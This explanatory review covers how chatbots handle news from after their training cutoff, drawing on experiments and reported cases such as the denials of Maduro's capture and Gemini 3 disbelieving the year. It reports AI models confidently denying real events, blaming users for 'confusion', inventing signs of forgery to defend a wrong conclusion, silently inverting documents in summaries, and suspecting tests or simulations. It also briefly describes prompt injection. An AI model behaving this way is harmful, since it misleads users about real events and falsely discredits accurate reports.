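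If the same applies to later dates, a system prompt that only gives today's date is less effective than one that also states what follows from it, for instance that ministers may have left office since the cutoff. Ding and colleagues did not test later dates, which are also harder to handle because the model has to allow for facts it does not have.

### Supplied text against memory

A pasted article or a search result may contradict what a model learned in training. Early experiments created such conflicts artificially. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the names in passages that contained the answer to a question, and models still gave the answer they had learned in training 47 per cent of the time. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), Xie and colleagues used fluent passages that supported a different answer from the learned one, and models gave the passage's answer 96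 per cent of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), which reports both figures, attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence.

Xie and colleagues also found that models are more likely to keep a memorised answer when part of the supplied text agrees with it. Search results about news are often mixed in this way. A search for Elena Varga the day after her resignation may return that morning's report together with a ministry page that still lists her as minister. Supplying more text that supports one answer can help. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2022 experiment in which models given 50 to 100 passages fell back on memorised answers less than 3.6 per cent of the time.

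Researchers have looked for the parts of a model that settle conflicts between memory and supplied text, but have not found a single part that does so consistently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, in a test called ParaConflict, components that favour memory in one case can favour the supplied text when the conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one component is therefore unlikely to make a model reliably follow the supplied text.

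*ClashEval* (2024) altered the facts in passages by small and large amounts and found that models accepted a passage less often the further it was from the answer they gave from memory. *Task Matters* (2025) found a similar pattern for questions that models were supposed to answer from memory, which they did more often when the passage was less plausible. In a study that *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites, GPT-5.2 answered 89.2 per cent of such questions correctly without a conflict and 33.7 per cent when a plausible passage contradicted its memory.

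In these experiments the passage is false, so a model that resists it gets the answer right. For events after the cutoff, the model's memory is often out of date, and the same resistance leads it to deny a real event. Some resistance is still reasonable, since one article should convince a model more readily that a minister has resigned than that a minister has been abducted. The results above cannot show whether models resist too much, because these tests always count more resistance as better.

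A fairer test would mix real reports of events after the cutoff with equally surprising invented ones. Kale's questions about changes of office meet part of this standard, since the events were real. Kale traced most failed searches to the queries and the pages, which suggests that models usually accepted a good report of an ordinary change once they had found one. This result doesn't show how they treat extraordinary news.

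### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Extraordinary news tests whether a model can tell an unlikely event from an impossible one. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a language model that judged videos only by their content labelled a real construction accident as fake, on the grounds that an impalement on a steel bar was "highly improbable". The same reasoning gave the right answer for a video claiming that an asteroid had struck the moon, but the model also wrote that there had been no credible reporting of an impact, which cannot be established without a search.

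Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether models distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "The car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" describes an odd but possible event. Replacing "explorer" with "brake" makes the event impossible, though "brake" fits the topic better. A model passes if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability. Each comparison used 154 English pairs and 57 Mandarin pairs. The test covered base models from families including Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

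The models did well when the possible sentence was also typical, such as a doctor discovering a cure. In pairs like the one about the parking ticket, where the impossible word suits the topic and the possible word does not, every model scored at or below chance. Michaelov and colleagues repeated the English test on ten Pythia models, a research series, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). None of them, regardless of size, scored above chance on these pairs at any stage of training.

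The probability a model assigns to a sentence is a rough measure of whether the model can tell what is possible, because it also depends on how common the words are and how well they fit together. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked at models' internal activity instead. They ran pairs of sentences from different categories, such as improbable and impossible events, through a model and averaged the differences between their activations. This gave them a direction inside the model that separates the two categories. They then checked whether the direction sorted new sentences correctly.

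In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions matched or outperformed sentence probabilities, sometimes by a wide margin. This held for difficult pairs from the collection Michaelov and colleagues used for their English test. Lepori and colleagues call those sentences inconceivable and reserve "impossible" for violations of natural law, such as baking a cake in a freezer. The distinction between improbable and impossible appeared last as models grew larger or trained for longer.

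So the information is often present in a model even when its word predictions do not reflect it. Neither study tested how a chatbot judges news reports. Resignations, arrests and invasions are all physically possible, and these experiments make it conceivable, but do not demonstrate, that a model would wrongly call one impossible. The reliance on familiar combinations of words is a more specific reason for concern. A true report may combine a person, a place and an action that rarely appeared together in the training text, so a model may rate a false report of a routine event as more likely.

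### Judging claims from after the cutoff

Studies of automated fact-checking come closer to news because they use claims that people have actually made. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, dating from 2007 to 2024, which professional fact-checkers had already rated. The models had to label each claim true or false, or give no verdict. Most did better on claims from after their cutoffs, the opposite of what one would expect.

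| Model | Accuracy before the cutoff | Accuracy after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.33% | 68.55% |

A larger Llama model scored around 55 per cent on both. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models on some later material, and that models may rely on the style of a claim. They also note that a claim made after the cutoff can be about an event that happened before it.

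Another possible reason is that most claims that reach fact-checkers are false. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 claims from ClaimReview, the fact-checking scheme from which Saju and colleagues took their newer claims. Fact-checkers had rated 76.3 per cent of them false and only 4.3 per cent true, with the rest in between. On these claims, a model that labelled everything "false" would be right at least three-quarters of the time. High accuracy on recent claims therefore does not rule out indiscriminate distrust, which would be a serious fault when a user asks about a real event.

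The accuracy figures also leave out claims without a verdict. GPT-4o gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims, so its overall accuracy of 73.31 per cent means that it labelled about 42 per cent of all claims correctly. GPT-3.5 abstained less and labelled about 58 per cent correctly, but it made more errors. If a wrong verdict loses three times as many points as a right one gains, as in the payoffs used for Varga, GPT-4o scores higher than GPT-3.5, though both would have scored slightly better by never answering.

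*RealFactBench* (2025) reports the opposite trend. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 70.07 per cent on claims from before 2024 to 48.74 per cent on its most recent claims. A different mix of true and false claims could by itself explain why accuracy rose in one test and fell in the other. Neither pair of figures shows whether the model became worse at telling true claims from false ones or whether only its tendency to call claims false changed.

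Guo and colleagues separated the two by scoring true and false claims about the same events. They first asked GPT-4o-mini, which has a cutoff of October 2023, what it knew about 20 news events or topics. For eight of them, the model reported no reliable knowledge and could recall no specific facts. These included the collapse of a Baltimore bridge in March 2024 and Iran's missile attack on Israel that April.

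They then showed the model 800 AI-generated false claims about these eight events and asked it to give a verdict on each and name its basis. The model reported no reliable basis for its verdict on 398 claims, where its confidence averaged 2.31 out of 5. For another 370 it relied on general knowledge, and its confidence averaged 4.36. General knowledge is enough to reject, for example, a claim that the World Economic Forum implants microchips in people. The model recognised a familiar conspiracy theory in 31 claims and claimed to recall a relevant fact for only one.

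Such self-reports are imperfect. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, one of the eight supposedly unknown subjects was Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government that the Heritage Foundation launched in 2022, well before the model's cutoff.

In the main experiment, the model role-played various American adults and rated the believability of 40 true claims and 240 of the false ones on a scale from 1 to 7. The true claims averaged 4.03 and the false claims for which it had reported no basis averaged 3.75, both close to the middle of the scale. A true claim had about a 60 per cent chance of being rated higher than one of these false claims, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Under the assumptions of the earlier signal detection table, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.36, compared with 1 for the invented model without search.

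That is roughly what one would expect from a model that can judge a claim only by its wording. The role-playing may have made the model's judgements less accurate, and another model invented the false claims, so the exact figure is unlikely to hold in ordinary conversations. Still, the result supports abstaining or searching much more than it supports a confident denial.

### What post-training does to hedging

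Post-training can change both how often a model expresses doubt and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that before post-training, the model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often they were right. The match was clearly worse afterwards.

In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human raters. Zhou and colleagues found evidence in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that reward models give lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. Like right-or-wrong grading, this would push a model towards answering without hedging, so it cannot explain why a model becomes more doubtful when it reads about a recent event.

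Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, measured a form of doubt closer to hedging about recent events. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in the style of institutional reports. Both documents in a pair had the same structure, but one presented a claim that models agree with as the conclusion of a large study, while the other presented a conflicting claim. Models had to summarise each document. A faithful summary reports the claim as written, with or without a separate note of disagreement. Another language model sorted the unfaithful summaries into types. "Hedging" covered summaries that cast doubt on the report by changing "confirmed" to "claims" or "alleges". In a "silent inversion", the summary stated the opposite of the document without warning.

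All 22 models and training versions were less faithful to the documents they disagreed with. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points when the models summarised directly. It was small after supervised fine-tuning and grew most in preference training, the stage in which a model sees pairs of replies and learns to favour the better one. For Tulu 3 70B, another model from the Allen Institute for AI, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points. The increase was larger still for documents on health, science and social bias, which Zahraei and colleagues group as safety content.

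| Tulu 3 70B's summaries of safety documents it disagreed with | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90.9% | 36.3% |
| Hedged | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| Silently inverted | 6.2% | 46.9% |

Preference training therefore made hedging only a little more common. Its main effect was to make the model state the opposite of what it had read. If a model treated a report of Varga's resignation the same way, it would probably write a summary in which she remains in office. That error is harder for a reader to notice than a cautious "allegedly".

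The tone of the source also affects the kind of error. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, hedging became the most common fault and silent inversions almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 replies. They suggest that models are less confident when a text asserts its claim less forcefully.

Asking a model to reason before it writes often made its summaries less faithful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99 per cent of the documents it agreed with when it summarised directly, but only 42.4 per cent when it reasoned first. It often treated a document as a parody or a thought experiment. This result comes closest to unwarranted doubt about real news, because the model accepted the claims in these documents. For documents with opposing claims, the faithful share fell from 66.7 to 10.3 per cent.

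Zahraei and colleagues tested 15 models with an instruction to be faithful. Faithfulness improved modestly on average, but five models did not benefit, and some became less faithful. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note that it was false. The instruction told it not to add any opinion, so it stopped adding these notes, and its faithfulness on content about health and social bias fell by 26.3 points. A developer who tells a chatbot to "just report the news" could also stop it from adding such notes, which are the most useful kind of caution.

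### Whether training against misinformation makes models distrust news

A popular explanation for why chatbots reject real events is that their training to resist misinformation carries over to true reports. This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have isolated the effect. To do so, researchers would have to train two copies of one model that differ only in their examples about misinformation, then show both copies real and invented reports of events after their cutoff.

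The nearest substitute is a training experiment in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. Zahraei and colleagues gave two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the same post-training, except that they left the safety examples, which cover much more than misinformation, out of one copy's data. Leaving them out made the model more faithful to the safety documents it disagreed with, by 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 after preference training. This supports part of the explanation, since safety training did make the model less willing to report a claim as written.

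However, the gap after preference training fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points across all the documents. On factual and mathematical content, the model without safety training was slightly less faithful than before. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that unfaithfulness on this content comes mainly from the model's own knowledge. The documents the model resisted were also wrong, so the experiment shows that it failed to report false claims accurately, but not that it fails to believe true ones.

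Evidence from the reward model also gives the explanation only limited support. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, the reward model used for Tulu 3 scored faithful summaries above unfaithful ones in 78.6 per cent of pairs on safety content and 97.4 per cent on subjective questions. The incentive to report accurately was weaker on safety content, where models did worst, but it was still present. The training data clearly has some influence, since rebuilding the preference examples so that faithful summaries counted as the better replies cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

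The results on their control documents suggest a different cause. The gap was close to zero for these documents, which dealt with political, moral and unsettled scientific questions on which a model has no firm belief. If news followed a similar pattern, the most important factor would be whether an event contradicts something the model remembers. A report of Varga's resignation does, while a report of a bridge collapse in a city the model knows little about does not. That conflict alone could produce denials, even in a model with no training against misinformation.

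The two causes can also work together. One result from Guo and colleagues shows that general suspicion can lower belief in true claims. When they briefed models on persuasion techniques common in misinformation, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average belief in true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 on the seven-point scale, while its belief in false ones did not fall. When they added a reminder that a persuasive style does not make a claim false, belief in true claims rose and belief in false ones fell.

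This was an instruction in a prompt, and training may work differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a cutoff of January 2025, so most of the events were not new to it. Most were new to GPT-4o-mini, which reacted in the opposite way when given the same briefing without the reminder. Its belief in true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.20, and its belief in the false claims for which it had no basis fell from 3.75 to 2.90. Teaching a model about misinformation can evidently make it better at telling true claims from false ones, or just more suspicious in general.

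## Reported failures: ChatGPT on the capture of Maduro and Gemini 3 on the current year

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Within hours President Donald Trump had announced the capture and major news organisations had reported it. When Brian Barrett, executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it, two replied that it had not happened. Users had found a broader problem with Google's new Gemini 3 in November 2025, when it denied that the year was 2025. Both cases come from ordinary use of commercial products, so they are closer than the laboratory experiments to what readers encounter. Their causes are harder to establish, however, because nobody controlled the conditions.

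### What the chatbots replied to Wired

ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen", and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela or captured Maduro. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, quotes the reply in its *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes more of it in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, including ChatGPT's suggestion that the user's "confusion" might have come from "sensational headlines", "social media misinformation" or a mix-up between sanctions or rhetoric and real military action.

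Perplexity, a search engine built on language models, replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It said Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that any sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events".

Both replies are denials, and Perplexity's also casts doubt on the news. Its remark about credible reporting is a claim about the information available to everyone, and it was false because the reporting already existed. CJR calls the answer "technically accurate" because of the words "late 2025". That seems too generous, because the date applies only to the statement that Maduro was still president and not to the statement that there had been no invasion.

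Each reply also contained a guess about why the user had asked. A model with no news from January has no evidence about whether the user read a hoax or an accurate report. The guess does further harm by giving the user reason to distrust accurate reports they have seen. It is also consistent with the popular idea that training against misinformation makes models treat news as suspect, though the wording of two replies cannot establish what caused them.

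Two other chatbots did better. Claude's reply to Wired opened with a sentence that reads as a denial, but Claude then searched the web and gave a summary with sources. Google's chatbot also got the news right, and Marcus counts neither as a failure. Claude's opening sentence was still a mistake, because a reader who stopped there would have been misled in the same way as ChatGPT's user. Claude could have avoided the mistake by searching before it wrote anything.

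### The dispute over the cause

Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior". The version of ChatGPT Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid. Marcus, whom Barrett consulted, similarly argues that language models are tied to the time of their training and lack a stable picture of the world that they can revise, and that search and other additions work inconsistently.

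A cutoff cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude and Gemini run on language models with cutoffs too. On 5 January, Tow Center researchers gave ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center argues that if the cutoff were the limit, ChatGPT's answers would have been out of date every time, so the problem must be that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

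Barrett's wording may have contributed. The question evidently presupposed the capture, since Perplexity rejected its premise. In the tests by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, models were worse at deciding to search when a question had no cue such as a year or the word "recent".

Marcus offers a different reason for the change. When he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett, it seemed to have the news right, and he concluded that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". He suspects that AI companies employ many people to make such corrections, but he gives no evidence that anyone made one in this case. A patch on 3 January would also explain why the Tow Center got a correct answer on the 5th, so it is impossible to tell from that answer alone whether OpenAI patched the problem or ChatGPT is erratic about when it searches.

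Two later reports make a patch less likely. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), published by the Indian news site Republic World on 5 January, reports how four chatbots answered questions about the capture. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it and cited sources, while ChatGPT contradicted itself from one question to the next. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, an April post on the blog Howling Infinite, describes a similar experience. The blogger had mentioned Maduro's removal in passing during a conversation about American foreign policy, and ChatGPT insisted at length that Maduro was in Caracas and still president.

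| When | Who asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January, hours after the raid | Wired | ChatGPT and Perplexity denied the capture; Claude and Gemini reported it |
| 3 January, a couple of hours later | Marcus | ChatGPT seemed to have the news right |
| By 5 January | Republic World | ChatGPT wavered; Perplexity, Gemini and Grok confirmed the capture |
| 5 January | CJR | ChatGPT searched and answered correctly |
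| April | Howling Infinite | ChatGPT denied the capture |

Together, these reports favour the Tow Center's explanation. OpenAI may well have corrected something, but for months ChatGPT kept making the same error when the capture came up as an aside, which is when a model has the least reason to search.

The Republic World test also shows a failure that a missed search cannot explain. Asked whether Trump had captured Maduro, ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts, so it had presumably searched, yet it presented the reports as speculation. Asked next whether the capture was the start of an American takeover, it answered "Not yet in the strict sense", which implies that the capture took place. When the writer asked whether the operation was legal, ChatGPT replied that Trump was not the sitting president and that the event was fictitious. A product that decides separately for each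 message whether to search could easily give such inconsistent answers.

The reply about Trump is also odd given the model's reported cutoff. Republic World identifies the model as GPT-5.2 and gives its cutoff as 31 August 2025, seven months after Trump took office. If that is right, the model denied something that its training text must have covered many times. The mistake would make more sense in a model with the cutoff that Wired reported, September 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Perhaps ChatGPT passed the question to an older model, or perhaps GPT-5.2's knowledge of 2025 was thin, but the published replies aren't enough to tell.

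Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that something in the wording or context led the system to use less computing power on the question, and that the answer may therefore have come from stale data. "Fraud" could refer to abuse of the service, in which case the classification had little to do with the news. But if surprising questions are more likely to trigger such a filter, the system reduces effort when the model is unsure and a search would help most.

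### Whether a denial was defensible without search

Even with an old cutoff and no search, ChatGPT could have replied that its information ended in September 2024 and that it had not looked for anything newer. Instead, it wrote "That didn't happen". The denial is a separate fault, which neither Wired's explanation nor the Tow Center's accounts for.

One could defend the denial on the grounds that the event was very unlikely. Suppose a model without search assigns a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to the United States having captured Maduro since its cutoff. With the likelihood ratio of 50 from the example of Varga's resignation, the user's question raises this only to about 5 per cent, and a plain denial gives the best result on average.

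That ratio is much too low for an event of this size. Hardly anyone asks why the United States has captured a foreign president when it hasn't, but a large share of users may ask on the day it does. If 1 user in 50 asks after a real capture and 1 in 500,000 asks without one, the ratio is 10,000 and the probability rises to about 91 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern should hold for most world news, since the least likely events often draw the most questions. If a model's answer depends only on how unlikely an event is, it will tend to deny major events that did happen.

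Whether to call the failure "expected behavior" or, as the Tow Center does, a "product defect" is partly a question of who is responsible. Wired advised users to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past. The Tow Center objects that users cannot see or control the signals that determine whether a chatbot searches, and that the companies advertise the opposite of what happened. OpenAI says in its marketing that ChatGPT will choose to search based on what the user asks, and Perplexity promises content "sourced from the Web in real time". A fault can be a defect even if engineers could predict it. The Tow Center has the better argument here, because users were asking a product sold as current about that day's biggest news story.

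### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, tried Gemini 3 a day before its public release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, quotes Karpathy's account. Gemini denied that it was 2025, and when Karpathy supplied articles and images from that year, it replied that they were all fake. It accused him of producing them with generative AI, listed supposed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries, and cited tiny details in image thumbnails as signs of forgery.

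Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini's search results showed that he had been right, and it corrected its answer. He also thought Google might have given him an earlier version with an outdated system prompt.

With search off, all the evidence came from the user, who could in principle have forged it, so some caution was reasonable. But the pages were genuine, so the model must have made up the "dead giveaways" of forgery to defend a conclusion it had already reached. A cautious model would have written that it could not check the year.

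Gemini 3's low abstention rate on other questions may be related. On AA-Omniscience, the recall test that penalises errors, it answered 53 per cent of questions correctly, more than any earlier model. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one rather than abstaining 88 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 26 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It therefore abstained on only about 6 per cent of all questions. A model that rarely abstains might also invent an explanation for a date it cannot account for, although nobody has tested this link.

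### Right answers and disbelieving reasoning

Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, found a failure that was harder to recognise than Karpathy's. She described it on the forum LessWrong, and Mowshowitz reports her findings. Blair had asked Gemini 3 to edit her newsletter, which is non-fiction. Google shows users a lightly summarised version of the model's reasoning, and in it Gemini treated the text as a "purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025, but Gemini treated it as a future date. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, as an invented model. The editing suggestions Blair received showed no sign of these errors.

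Another user, writing as Williawa, reported that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of sessions in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and sometimes doubted its own web search results too. Turning on search had fixed the problem in Karpathy's case, but evidently it did not work reliably.

In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026), the programmer Jeff Kaufman quotes from Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on four questions he asked in February 2026, three months after the model's release.

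| Question | How Gemini's reasoning treated the material |
|---|---|
| Who leads the Department of War? | News snippets from 2026 suggested "alternate reality or satire" |
| Which language models are at the frontier? | GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 were part of "fictional projections" |
| Did the vice president host an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House? | The search results were "almost certainly simulated", and the question was probably a test |
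| What are the most surprising events of 2026 so far? | Possible explanations included "a miscalibrated system clock" and a testing mode |

Gemini correctly named Pete Hegseth in answer to the first question. Kaufman found that it nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and he mainly objected to the time and computation it spent treating the present as a giant hypothetical.

The excerpts also suggest that a confident answer from such a model mostly reflects the quality of the pages it retrieved. For the question about the vice president, Gemini's reasoning gave the news a very low credence, yet its plan was to answer as though the search results were "current reality", with a disclaimer only if necessary. This mismatch helps the reader here because the results were genuine, but a model that goes along with whatever it retrieves would presumably repeat a hoax just as readily.

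Gemini's reasoning treated the last question in the table as a request for a forecast "framed as 'current news'", and Gemini searched for scheduled events. This approach also risks reporting a planned summit as one that took place. Kaufman does not reproduce the answer, so it is unknown whether this happened.

In the experiments on summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse when it reasoned first and took documents for parodies. Kaufman's examples suggest that a model can reason this way and still answer correctly.

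### Suspicion of tests and other proposed causes

Blair's explanation is that Google gave Gemini 3 too much reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results on set tasks. Many of those tasks resemble tests, so a model trained on thousands of them may come to treat any unusual situation as a test, including a date that appears to be in the future. Blair adds that this habit may have raised Gemini's test scores, which would have given Google little reason to remove it.

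In support, Blair reports that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment at 99 per cent or more. During a casual coding task, its estimates of the chance that it was being evaluated ranged from 10 to 65 per cent. These figures are weak evidence because models are poor at reporting on themselves, as Qian and colleagues found with economic facts. Researchers are also much more likely than other users to ask a model whether it is being tested, so the question itself gives the model a reason to raise its estimate.

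Suspicion of a test could nevertheless lead a model to disbelieve recent news. In text from before 2025, nearly every detailed account of events in 2026 is fiction, prediction or an invented example, so a model trained on that text has some basis for treating a news story from 2026 as invented. The inference is wrong, however, because every conversation with a released model takes place after its training text ends, whether or not the conversation is a test, so a date after the cutoff is not evidence of a test.

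Disbelief about the date could also cause the suspicion of a test, rather than result from it. In Kaufman's example about the vice president, Gemini cited the date in its prompt as evidence that someone was testing it. Suspicion of a test also does not seem necessary for disbelief, since only two of his four excerpts mention a test. In the other two, Gemini treated the news as satire or speculation.

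A reader of Kaufman's post suggested another cause in the comments on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026). In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in a web page for a model to obey when it reads the page. These instructions often work only if the model accepts strange claims about its situation, so training a model to resist them might also make it resist strange news. This would explain doubts about search results, but it fits less well with Blair's case, where Gemini doubted the date in the system prompt, which comes from the developer and which a model should trust most. No experiment has tested the idea.

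Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* tested the role of reinforcement learning. It compared the finished Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. The two sets behaved very similarly on most safety measures, including how often they recognised an evaluation. The researchers had not expected this, and they do not extend the finding to other companies' models. It counts against Blair's guess, but she had used Gemini 3 Pro, which was not part of the comparison, and recognising a real evaluation is different from mistaking a newsletter for one.

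### What the training experiments found

A follow-up study from Google DeepMind, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, examined this disbelief about the year, which the researchers call date confusion. They gave Gemini 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026, and a second model judged the replies. A reply counted as confused if Gemini expressed doubt, in its reasoning or its answer, that the year was 2026.

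The sample replies for supervised fine-tuning often come from another model, called the teacher. To test whether Gemini had picked up date confusion from its teacher, the researchers trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, taken before post-training, on the same 10,000 prompts with replies from different teachers. The prompts came from the training data for Olmo 3, an open model that does not show date confusion. The copy trained on replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro was confused about the date. The copy trained on Olmo's original replies, which came from two other open models, was not, and replies from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar result. Since only the replies differed, they must have been the main cause of the confusion.

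The researchers then looked for the replies responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's reply or Olmo's mentioned a date.

| Replies to the 734 prompts with dates | Replies to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost unchanged |

Deleting the bad examples hardly helped, but replacing them with good ones removed the problem. Google DeepMind suggests that date confusion is consistent with the rest of Gemini's replies, so a model trained on those replies develops the same behaviour even without examples of it. A developer would therefore have to train the model on examples that correctly handle dates after its cutoff.

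In the same experiment, for 2,327 prompts, one of the replies mentioned that the model might be in a simulation. Swapping the teacher for those prompts changed date confusion no more than swapping it for the same number of random prompts would be expected to. Replies about dates had a far larger effect than replies about simulations, which suggests that Gemini's disbelief about the year is mostly a separate learned habit, only loosely connected to any suspicion that it is being tested.

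Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the date confusion in an earlier model. The study shows that Gemini 3 Flash can inherit the confusion from a teacher model, but not how the teacher acquired it. The researchers point out that once one model has acquired a behaviour, for instance through reinforcement learning, it is easier to pass on to later models. Blair could therefore be right about how the habit began but wrong about the stage of training at which any particular Gemini model acquired it.

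### Earlier and later Geminis, and open models

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, had the same problem, which a user of Google's developer forum described in April 2025 in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. In its reasoning while working on a script, the model wrote that dates in 2025 were "far in the future" and attributed them to the clock on the user's computer. When the user asked what day it was, the model apologised for its error and then wrote that 3 April 2025 was "only about a year from now".

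The date confusion also outlasted the original Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro both showed it in Google DeepMind's tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher, showed more of it than the copies that learned from its replies. In 2026 another forum user reported, in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, that Gemini in Google's coding tool, Antigravity, had offered to add references about a war to a website and had made up the links. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user current, working links. One explanation is that the app searched the web and the coding tool did not, which is simpler than the possibility the user raised, that Google had trained the two differently.

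Other companies' models share the trait to some degree. A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind study reported a quick test of two of Google's Gemma models and one Qwen model. The Gemma models expressed disbelief about the date, but not much more than the Qwen model did. If a larger test gave the same result, common training practices would be a better explanation than anything specific to Google.

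*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested Meta's Llama models by changing the date in the system prompt and then asking them standard benchmark questions on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. Llama's prompt format prints a fixed line with the knowledge cutoff, December 2023, directly above today's date. With dates that lowered a benchmark score by at least 10 percentage points, the models refused or questioned the date in 11 to 52 per cent of their replies. With dates that lowered it by less than 3 points, they did so in at most 2 per cent of replies on knowledge and mathematics, and 9 per cent on instructions.

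Some of the harmful dates, such as 1941 and 1963 for one small Llama model, were absurd because they fell decades before the model's own cutoff. The software that counted refusals also searched for set phrases such as "I cannot", which can appear in answers that aren't refusals. The range of 11 to 52 per cent is therefore close to a worst case. Models from four other developers also had a cutoff line next to the date, and none lost a significant amount of accuracy.

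### How far single cases can be trusted

A single well-documented reply can prove that a failure is possible, and it preserves the wording. An accuracy score would have shown that two chatbots answered Wired incorrectly, but not that they also blamed the user's confusion and misinformation. Kaufman's and Blair's excerpts showed disbelief that any test of final answers would have missed.

Such reports are very weak evidence of how often chatbots fail, because people post the failures and not the correct answers. If a million people asked a chatbot about a major news story and it denied the story in only 0.1% of conversations, 1,000 people would still have a striking screenshot to post, and those screenshots would look the same as if it had failed half the time.

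Comparisons between products are just as unreliable. Wired's result is weak evidence that Claude and Gemini handle breaking news better than ChatGPT and Perplexity. If each of the four chatbots had an even chance of denying the capture, exactly two would fail in 37.5 per cent of such tests, more often than any other number. Perplexity also gave Republic World the right answer within two days. The Tow Center's single correct reply from ChatGPT shows that it could find the news on 5 January, but not that it did so reliably. A chatbot that failed half the time would have an even chance of passing that test.

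## Tests of chatbots on the same day's news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots get the news wrong. They asked several chatbots the same questions about news that was only hours old and counted both the right and wrong answers.

Their study, led from Stanford University, ran from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services, in English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions a day from each service's articles, about details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions, giving 12,600 answers. Every question began with the day's date and offered five options. The wrong options were close to the correct answer, such as a slightly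 different number. The models' knowledge cutoffs were all at least a year old, but each model could use its developer's search tool.

| Chatbot | All questions | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

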